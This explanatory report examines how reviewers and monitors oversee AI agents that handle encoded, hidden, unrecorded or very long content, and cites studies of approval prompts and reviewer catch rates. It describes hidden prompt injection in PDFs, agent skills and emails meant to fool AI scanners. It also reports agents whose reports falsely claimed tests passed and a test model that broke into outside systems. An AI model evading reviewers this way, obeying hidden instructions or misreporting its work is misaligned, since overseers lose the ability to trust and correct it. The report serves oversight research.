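# Human oversight of AI agents that act on content reviewers cannot read

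## What does a reviewer of an AI agent see, and what makes content unreadable?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, files or a web browser. For example, if someone asks why last night's backup failed, the agent might read the logs, write and run a short program, look up an error message online and report back. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of software developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller, so the size of the increase is approximate.

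Human oversight of an agent means that people can see what it does and can stop or correct it. Reviewers mostly see an agent's actions through a record, but agents handle much material that people cannot read directly. An agent can unpack an archive, decode a string of symbols or run a compiled program in a single step. The reviewer may see only the archive's name or the undecoded symbols, and sometimes sees nothing.

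### The agent loop and its reviewers

The program that runs the model, called the harness, sends it the task and a list of available tools. The model replies in text, and the reply may contain a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or opening a page. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a loop in which the harness can ask the user for permission before it executes a sensitive call, then adds the result to the running record and repeats the process until the task ends. Users can set permissions for each tool, so that one always runs, another needs approval each time and another never runs.

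That running record is the agent's trajectory (many writers say transcript or log). Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, describe it as a sequence of triples, each made up of a thought, an action, and the result that came back. A modern harness can keep all of it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists the prompts, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts), the agent's replies, and each tool call with its arguments and result. Such a log records what passed between the model and the harness, which can be much less than everything that happened.

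People review agents at two moments. One is before a step, when the agent stops and waits for approval. The documentation of Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, shows a typical permission prompt. It has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a common command-line program), the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. The user can say yes, say yes and skip the question for similar commands in future, hand approvals over to an automatic mode, or say no. The prompt doesn't show what the tests do when they run. Many commands never produce a prompt, because Claude Code treats a built-in set as read-only, including the usual ones for listing, printing and searching files. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, a rival product. A sandbox, which is a restriction in the operating system, typically confines the agent to its current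 workspace, and a policy sets when the agent must stop and ask.

Agents' actions are increasingly approved by a monitor, an automated check, often another AI model, that scores or blocks an agent's steps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for Codex, a separate agent that approves or refuses actions that would leave the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. Claude Code's equivalent became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives one reason for the change, which is that users were approving 97% of prompts.

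The other moment comes afterwards, when someone reads the trajectory or, more often, just the work product. Reviewing the work product doesn't replace reviewing actions, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code the agent hands over. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The respondents came from social media and a paid panel and described their own habits, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

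A hurried reviewer may read only the agent's closing report, which is less reliable than the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such reports with the logs. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had run no tests, only text searches over the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contains no push. A reviewer who read the log could have caught either error.

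### A short trajectory, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent for last month's total sales. The shop's payment provider supplies the figures as a compressed file. Everything in this example is harmless.

| Step | What the log shows | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Download the file | The command, the address, the name `sales.zip` and its size | Everything inside the file |
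| Unpack it | The command and three file names: `orders.csv`, `total.py`, `readme.txt` | The contents of all three |
| Look at the orders | The first five rows; one has `SGkh` in its "note" field | The other 2,300 rows, and what `SGkh` means |
| Decode the note | A command containing `SGkh`, and its result, `Hi!` | Nothing of importance |
| Run the script | `python total.py` and one line of output, the total | The text of the script, the files it opened, any computer it contacted |
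| Answer the owner | A sentence giving the total | Whether the total is right |

The agent would have needed another program to read the download. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file-reading tool rejects `.zip` and other binary formats and directs the agent to a shell command or script that can read them. A reviewer therefore sees only what that command or script prints about the contents.

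The reviewer could read the decoded note because the agent decoded it in a separate command, and the log recorded the output. If the agent had decoded all the notes inside a script and saved them to a file, the log would show only the script's name and an empty result. The agent could then use the plain text on the disk while the reviewer still had only the encoded text, `SGkh`.

Running `total.py` is the step that could most surprise a reviewer. As Bühler and colleagues point out, a script appears in the trajectory as one command, whatever it does when it runs. The agent could have printed the script first, or a cautious reviewer could have asked it to, but neither happened here. If the owner had been approving steps by hand, the prompt would have shown only `python total.py` and perhaps a description, and the owner would have had to decide based on those.

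Real logs have the same gaps. Bühler and colleagues reproduce part of the log from a run in which an agent checks a bibliography for fabricated entries. Its first command prints an instruction file and the bibliography together, and the log marks the output as truncated, at 1,579 lines. In its next thought, the agent writes that the output was cut off and that it should list the titles instead.

### What "SGkh" is

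A computer file is a series of bytes, and a byte is eight bits, each 0 or 1. Some systems, often old ones, can carry only basic English letters, digits and punctuation. To send a photograph through such a system, a program has to rewrite the photograph's bytes as permitted characters. Base64 is the most familiar way to do this, and *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the internet standard for it. Base64 takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six bits. Each group represents a number from 0 to 63, which a fixed table turns into a character: capital letters for 0 to 25, small letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, `+` for 62 and `/` for 63.

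For the three characters "Hi!" it goes like this:

```
character      H          i          !
byte value     72         105        33
as bits        01001000   01101001   00100001

regrouped      010010   000110   100100   100001
value          18       6        36       33
base64         S        G        k        h
```

If the input does not divide evenly into groups of three bytes, the encoder fills the last group with zeros and marks the gap with equals signs, so "Hi" becomes `SGk=`. Decoding uses the same table and requires no secret. A person could decode three letters by hand in a minute or two.

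Practice helps only a little with reading base64 by eye, because how a letter is encoded depends on its position in a group of three characters. For example, "Hi!" becomes `SGkh`, but "aHi!" becomes `YUhpIQ==`.

Encoding therefore makes content hard for people to recognize but does little to protect it. Josefsson warns that it "visually hides" information such as passwords without providing confidentiality, and that this has caused security incidents. In his example, a user reporting an unrelated fault pastes in the record of a network exchange and gives away a password, because the user can see the whole record but doesn't realize that the string of symbols contains it.

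Encoding, compression, encryption and steganography differ in what a reader needs to recover the original. For encoding, the reader needs only the public rule. Compression also follows a public rule, but it makes files smaller by replacing repeated passages with short references to earlier ones. A stretch from the middle may mean nothing by itself, so in practice the reader needs the file from its beginning and a program to expand it. Encryption is designed to be unreadable without a key, even to someone who knows exactly which method the sender used. Steganography hides a message inside content that looks ordinary, such as a holiday photograph or a paragraph about the weather. The reader must first suspect that a message exists, and then needs the extraction rule and perhaps a key. Steganography is a type of covert channel, a way of passing information through something that nobody meant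 to carry messages. These operations can also be combined. A program may compress a file, encrypt the result and encode that for sending, and a reader has to undo the steps in reverse order.

### Why ordinary work is full of it

Agents routinely encounter content like this. An agent that handles email encounters base64 in nearly every attachment, in lines that the mail standard limits to 76 characters. The token that keeps someone signed in to a website is often three strings in a close variant of base64, joined by dots. Web pages embed small images in their source as encoded text. Developers minify the code that websites send to browsers, using a tool that strips the spacing and shortens the names so that pages load faster. The minified code runs normally but may put thousands of characters on one line. Software libraries come as archives. Servers compress their old logs to save space, so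 an agent investigating a fault from last month has to decompress them first.

This rules out the simplest precaution, treating all unreadable content as suspicious. An agent following that rule would constantly stop for mail attachments and icons, and its reviewer would soon start dismissing the warnings without checking them.

### Four kinds of unreadable content

Content can escape a reviewer in four ways, and a repair for one of them may do nothing for another.

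*Invisible* content is present in what the agent received or in a stored record, but the reviewer's screen does not display it. Some characters have no width and so do not appear, and a web page can contain text that its layout hides from human visitors. Delegation also produces large amounts of invisible content. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, which has its own conversation, the parent conversation receives only the final result. Anyone who reads only the parent's trajectory therefore does not see the subagent's intermediate steps.

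*Opaque* content appears on the screen, but the reviewer cannot read it. Examples include the Base64 string `SGkh`, minified code and encrypted files. Steganography fits this definition less neatly, since the reviewer can read the cover text and misses only the hidden message. An agent's reasoning can also be opaque. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers return it encrypted, so the user can read a log of the agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them.

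*Unrecorded* content never entered the log, so decoding cannot recover it. It includes whatever `total.py` opened or contacted, and anything that happens on somebody else's computer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that appears to send the same payment instruction twice. The transcript may show two messages and two responses, but a reviewer usually cannot tell from it whether the first request reached the payment service, or whether the service acted on it.

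*Hard-to-follow reasoning* is recorded and displayed in words or something close to words, but the reader still can't tell what the model is doing, perhaps because the text skips steps or uses terms in unusual senses. Unlike opaque content such as a base64 string, which has one correct decoding, this reasoning may have no rule to reverse. It may have several plausible readings and no authoritative way to choose among them.

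How a piece of content is classified depends partly on who is reviewing it. A monitor with a decoder can read `SGkh` even when a human reviewer can't. The classification can also change within a single run. The notes in the shop's file are opaque in the table, but once a script has decoded them into a file that nobody prints, the readable version is unrecorded.

### Plain text that nobody has time to read

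Length is a separate problem, because a trajectory written entirely in clear English may still go unread if it demands more attention than reviewers can give. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. More recent runs are far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent made some 554 tool calls and launched 79 subagents, and the run generated about 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), 89% of them in the subagents' work. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly ten million words, or about 650 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

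Pilditch and colleagues call this the human attention bottleneck, and note that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts. Their tool uses AI models to label the phases of a run and links each label to its place in the transcript, so a reviewer can jump to the part that looks odd. They acknowledge that a model that judges transcripts also produces more text to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and makes errors that are hard to check. Encoding and length also make each other worse, since a reviewer with 650 hours of plain reading ahead is unlikely to stop and decode a string.

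Developers and evaluators store trajectories partly as a form of oversight, but a stored record may provide little oversight if nobody reads the part that matters. An incident that Anthropic disclosed illustrates this. In January 2026, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside parties' systems during a hacking test. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The transcript recorded the break-in and stayed in storage until August. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but missed this one because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

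The company then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The transcripts let the company find the intrusion, notify the people affected and gain some assurance about the rest, but they did nothing to stop the intrusion, which the company did not notice for seven months. The search also depended on the signs of internet access appearing in plain text.

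## How often do people catch a dangerous step when they review an agent?

Unlike a stored log, an approval prompt lets a person stop a harmful command before it runs. Ordinary work offers little evidence of how often people do this, because dangerous prompts are rare and nobody labels them. The best evidence so far comes from an experiment that planted one dangerous prompt in each session and recorded how people responded.

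### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported the experiment in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approval system. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

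The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the classifier and 6 only by the tester. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
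| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the person and the classifier allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%, which is six fewer commands. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, whereas at their average rate of 13.6% they would have blocked about 16. Perhaps the commands that looked innocent to the classifier also looked innocent to people. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, adding a person as a second reviewer helps little.

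Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but the later group may also have contained more hasty people to begin with, because testers who approve everything quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

### What users do with real prompts

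Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, but that alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The plans that Claude Code presents for approval are better evidence of how carefully users review, and users reject 39% of those. Plans are written in prose and appear far less often than prompts, so many people evidently do read what the agent shows them when it is readable and infrequent. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

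In the field data, users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts. In the experiment, testers blocked 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones, but late in a session their rate was about 5%, not far above the users' 3%. This is discouraging, although the comparison is rough because the people and tasks differ.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 43% had a rule covering an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. With such a rule, the shop owner in the earlier example would never have seen a prompt for `python total.py`.

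Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as damage to a live production system, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rates among all sessions are presumably much lower, since these had been flagged. Users also chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions would contain more harm even if review was equally good in both modes. The gap is consistent with the experiment, but it isn't evidence enough to conclude that auto mode caused it.

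### How far the 13.6% and the 89% carry over

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was arguing for the new default when it published these numbers. It released the totals but not the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but the choice of commands and setting could have accounted for much of it.

The test setting probably made the testers more careful in some ways and less careful in others. People who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual. But the testers had no code of their own to lose, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a purpose-built environment mattered much. Developers at work have more at stake and know more about what a command would affect.

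People working on their own projects also know what they asked for, and the classifier is weakest at judging what a user has authorized. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of a previous version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its authorization. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some of these on their own projects. Knowing what was requested gives less of an advantage when a command is clearly dangerous and nobody asked for it, as in the tester study, so that study may understate what an attentive owner adds. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes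 changes to production systems.

The study also did not include encoded commands as a condition, so neither percentage applies directly to content that a person can't read. There is evidence that the classifier's 89% would not hold when the danger lies outside the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a rival system, tested five approval systems that judge an action from text, including auto mode. On one set of tasks, 14.8% to 18.8% ended in harm with these systems in place, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. On a second set, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm under auto mode. In one case, the agent ran a script that read a file of secrets and tried to send it out. The script's name suggested a routine check of software dependencies, and nothing in the command or the user's request indicated the danger.

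People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of errands by an agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, overreach was common, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Yan's study differs from Anthropic's in too many ways to attribute the gap between 59.6% and 13.6% to any one of them.

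Yan's participants were not consistently strict even when they could read the prompts. Thirty of the 34 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since people can welcome help they didn't ask for. Blocking rates therefore reflect both what people notice and what they are willing to accept.

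### Why people miss rare dangers

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on this kind of failure to Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people became less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watched. Later researchers separated two possible causes. An observer may become less able to tell a signal from the background (lower sensitivity), or may start to require stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion).

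The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study could have happened because testers became more willing to approve everything or because they became worse at recognizing danger. Telling which requires knowing how often they refused harmless commands (their false-positive rate) early and late in a session, and Anthropic did not publish this. An equally steep fall in that rate would indicate the first explanation, while a steady rate would indicate the second.

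A permission prompt, unlike Mackworth's signals, stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for medical and security screening, where the image remains until the examiner moves on. People still miss rare targets under those conditions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

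Experts show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. About 1% of the cases in that workload had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, but many of the missed cancers were plainly visible to people who expected to find some.

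Detection can get much worse when targets are even rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Nobody knows how often real agents propose seriously harmful commands, but for most users the rate is probably closer to 0.15% than to 1%.

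Lapses of attention partly explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of the rarer ones to mind wandering. Habit may also matter, since people who nearly always answer "absent" can start giving that answer before they have finished looking (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). A user who has pressed "yes" fifty times in a row could easily press it again before they have finished checking the next step.

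But rarity alone can't explain the 13.6%. The radiologists found 70% of the cancers at about 1% prevalence, and they knew that finding cancer was their job. Anthropic's testers thought their job was to get coding work done, and nobody had told them to look for dangerous commands. Most developers who see a permission prompt are in the same position as the testers.

### Looking at something without understanding it

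Attention helps only if the reviewer can understand the material. Wu and colleagues cite Bacchelli and Bird, who found that code reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. Agents make this problem more common because the reviewer often wrote none of the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers relied on indirect evidence, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

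Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but still passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects that the researchers could score (39%).

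Few of the failures happened because participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the supplied checks. In 40, they examined a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognized it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. Participants fixed the defect in two more cases by reading the code directly. One task required a running total of a customer's charges, and the planted defect was that the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

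Participants had little sense of when they had failed. After 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

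Watching an agent can also narrow what a person notices. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped them avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result.

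### What unreadable content should do to the rate

If reviewers can't read the content, they must decode the string or open the file before they can check it. Some people will skip that step. No one has measured how many, so the following calculation is only illustrative.

```
share caught = (share decoded     x catch rate once readable)
             + (share not decoded x catch rate while unreadable)

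             = (0.5 x 13.6%) + (0.5 x 0%)
             = 6.8%
```

If reviewers decode the dangerous command half the time, catch decoded commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, and miss the rest, the catch rate falls from 13.6% to 6.8%. Among 1,053 testers, that would mean about 72 blocked commands instead of 143. The late-session rate of 5% would fall to 2.5%.

Both assumptions could be wrong. A long string of symbols might make some reviewers suspicious enough to refuse it without decoding it. If reviewers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they couldn't read, the overall rate would not fall. But they would also refuse many harmless encoded commands, so the habit would probably not last. The reviewers who decode commands may also be the careful ones who would have caught the dangerous command anyway, which would make the loss smaller than calculated. The overall rate would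 probably still fall, but the size of the drop is a guess.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown reviewers the same dangerous commands in plain and encoded form and compared how many they block. The nearest evidence concerns prompts that omit important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that uninformative approval prompts were a factor in 31. Some prompts involved long commands that were hard to interpret. Others involved short commands, such as `python3 setup.py`, where approval authorized whatever the script contained. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people understand an agent mainly through what they can observe and review, and are less sure about its decisions and data use behind the scenes. Neither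 study measured how many dangerous steps people caught.

A small change to Anthropic's design would show whether people are less likely to catch a dangerous command when it is encoded. Half the testers could see the planted command in plain text and half could see it encoded, with some harmless encoded commands included to measure false alarms. Recording who decoded the string would also replace the invented 50% figure with a measured one.

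### Testing the reviewers

An organization that relies on human approval can run a similar test on its own staff. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend putting synthetic failures into the approval stream and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest tracking approvals per hour and the time spent on each decision, and setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds that load, the organization would slow the agents down or add reviewers.

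Many countries already require something similar at airports, where a system projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that a similar method can improve detection as well as measure it. Participants searching for a rare letter T among Ls found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback. But when people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit went mostly to the kind that appeared more often in the extra trials. If the same holds for commands, planting obvious file deletions would do little to help reviewers notice an encoded one, so the planted examples would have to include encoded content too.

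Such training also has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people read each image. Knowing about the danger also doesn't seem to be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

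Planted failures test whether a reviewer rejects a command, but a reviewer can reject one because it looks strange without understanding it. Reid and colleagues propose testing comprehension as well. An organization would take a sample of finished runs and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where someone could have intervened. It would then measure how accurate each account was, how long it took, which handoffs between agents it missed, and how confident the reviewer was. Confidence needs checking against accuracy because Dissanayake and colleagues found that people can be confident but wrong. Reid and colleagues report no results from trying this test.

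In the shop example, an examiner could ask the reviewer which files `total.py` opened and whether it contacted another computer. The log contains neither fact, so the correct answer is that the reviewer cannot tell. A confident "no" would earn no marks, even if it happened to be true. To score the other answers, the examiner would need a run for which someone had separately recorded everything the script did. The examiner could then give a second group the same run with the script's text printed in the log, and compare the two groups to see how much of the failure came from the reviewers and how much from the log.

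## How do an agent and its reviewers come to read the same content differently?

In the shop example, the owner couldn't check `total.py` because the log didn't include its text. But an agent and a reviewer can also read a file differently when both have opened it. Sometimes software shows people one version and passes the agent another. In other cases both receive the same symbols, but only one can decode them.

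### One file, two views

When a person opens a PDF, a program draws the page on the screen. An agent often works from text that another program has extracted from the same file. The two usually match, but they can differ because a PDF can store machine-readable text separately from the instructions for drawing the page. What a person sees and what an agent reads can also differ in web pages and emails. Separate text lets people search a document, copy from it or have a screen reader speak it aloud, so an agent can't simply ignore everything that a person wouldn't see.

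*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment on what assistants do when their view of a document differs from a reviewer's. It used two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five questions, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version also contained text that only software would find. Some of this text addressed AI systems directly: a request to name their provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line borrowed from *The Shining*. The hidden text also included an ordinary sixth question, to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Claude and Codex each received both versions in fresh sessions, with a request for a complete worked answer sheet.

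Both assistants answered the five questions and the challenge on the ordinary quiz. On the altered quiz, they also correctly solved the sixth question (t is 3 or 8). They didn't comply with the signature request or reproduce the line from the film, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity. Both disclosed what they had found. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that the extra question was in the file's text but not on the printed page, and that it had included the question for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content and not as instructions, but it still solved the extra question.

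Howard ran each assistant once on each version, and four answer sheets are too few to establish a failure rate. The assistants resisted text that looked like a command and accepted text that looked like part of the job, a pattern that seems plausible more generally. It's debatable whether accepting it was a mistake, since the user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and a quiz that had lost its sixth question through a layout fault would have looked much the same to the assistants. Howard objects that the document enlarged the assignment without the user's knowledge. An extra equation does no harm, but an extra payee in a list of invoices could, and someone checking the printed list would not know where the additional payment came from.

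The mismatch was easy to catch here because the assistants wrote about it. A teacher would find six answers to a five-question quiz and a note explaining why. An agent that found an extra step in a document might carry it out before reporting it, or leave the step out of its final report. The reviewer could still check the log, which may contain the extracted text the agent received, but text that was invisible in the original can be invisible there too.

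### Hidden instructions in agent skills

The same mismatch affects agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and files that an agent loads to gain an ability. People often install skills written by strangers, and a careful user may read the instructions first. But formatting those instructions for display can remove text that the model still receives, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Skills Lie*. They added hidden malicious instructions to an otherwise legitimate skill and tried it on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. The hidden instructions, which a user reading the formatted page would not have seen, influenced both models, and their outputs included plans to use tools in sensitive ways.

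Attackers have used this in practice. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats to agent skills, describes a coordinated malware campaign in February 2026 that used more than 30 skills. The report also lists hidden instructions among the threats found in real skills. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, draws on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, up from about 3,000 in February.

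VirusTotal examined 35,878 skills, but that figure is not a count of skills that hid something. The skills aren't a random sample either, since people may be more likely to submit a file that worries them. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports a broader count by the security company ESET, which analyzed roughly 900,000 skills and classed about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000, or about one in 300, as malicious. Those 3,000 include every kind of malicious skill, and many malicious skills have no need to hide their instructions because plenty of users never read them. ESET could also have missed skills that hide their instructions well.

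A skill that contains invisible characters isn't necessarily malicious. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on a security blog, reports a scan of two public skill collections in early 2026 that found invisible characters in both but nothing clearly malicious. Copying text from a website or a word processor can easily introduce such characters. A scanner that rejected every skill containing one would therefore reject some harmless skills, though that may be acceptable for skills that will run with a user's permissions.

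### Hidden text in email

Email has produced more field evidence, and much of it concerns attacks on the reviewer instead of the agent. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email disguised as a Booking.com invoice. It contained text, invisible to the recipient, that instructed AI scanners to classify the email as harmless. Planting instructions in material that an AI system reads while doing another task is called prompt injection. In June 2026, Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* reported that almost all the prompt injection the company had seen in real attacks was an attempt to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools.

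Paubox, an email security company, reports that hidden text aimed at AI filters appeared in less than 1% of the phishing traffic that researchers had observed. These attacks still matter for oversight because an organization may install a monitor to read what its staff can't, and attackers can then target the monitor. In the Booking.com case, the hidden text could affect every reader except the recipient.

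A much larger campaign had a different purpose from the one its discoverers expected. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft searched email for a particular set of invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol. AI security researchers had shown that attackers could use these characters to pass instructions to a model. The search flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily total reached about 2.37 million later that month, and volumes stayed high on weekdays until mid-May.

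Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to AI systems. The emails were ordinary phishing about business loans, and the senders had used invisible characters to keep mail filters from recognizing financial words. Senders matching this pattern accounted for about 96% of the flagged volume. The count of millions of messages with invisible characters is therefore not evidence of attacks on agents. In these emails the mismatch is reversed, since the person sees a normal sentence and the filter may misread it.

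Other layers of protection, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. Microsoft's first search for those characters also matched emails containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which legitimately include them. After Microsoft excluded these emoji, the remaining matches from before the campaign came mostly from mail systems and from researchers testing or forwarding examples.

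Microsoft's filter can also read a picture of the message as the recipient would see it. The picture would reveal a disguised word that a monitor given only the raw text might miss, but a monitor that relied only on the picture would miss an instruction that appears only in the text passed to an agent. A reviewer therefore needs to know which version of the content the agent received as well as what the page looks like.

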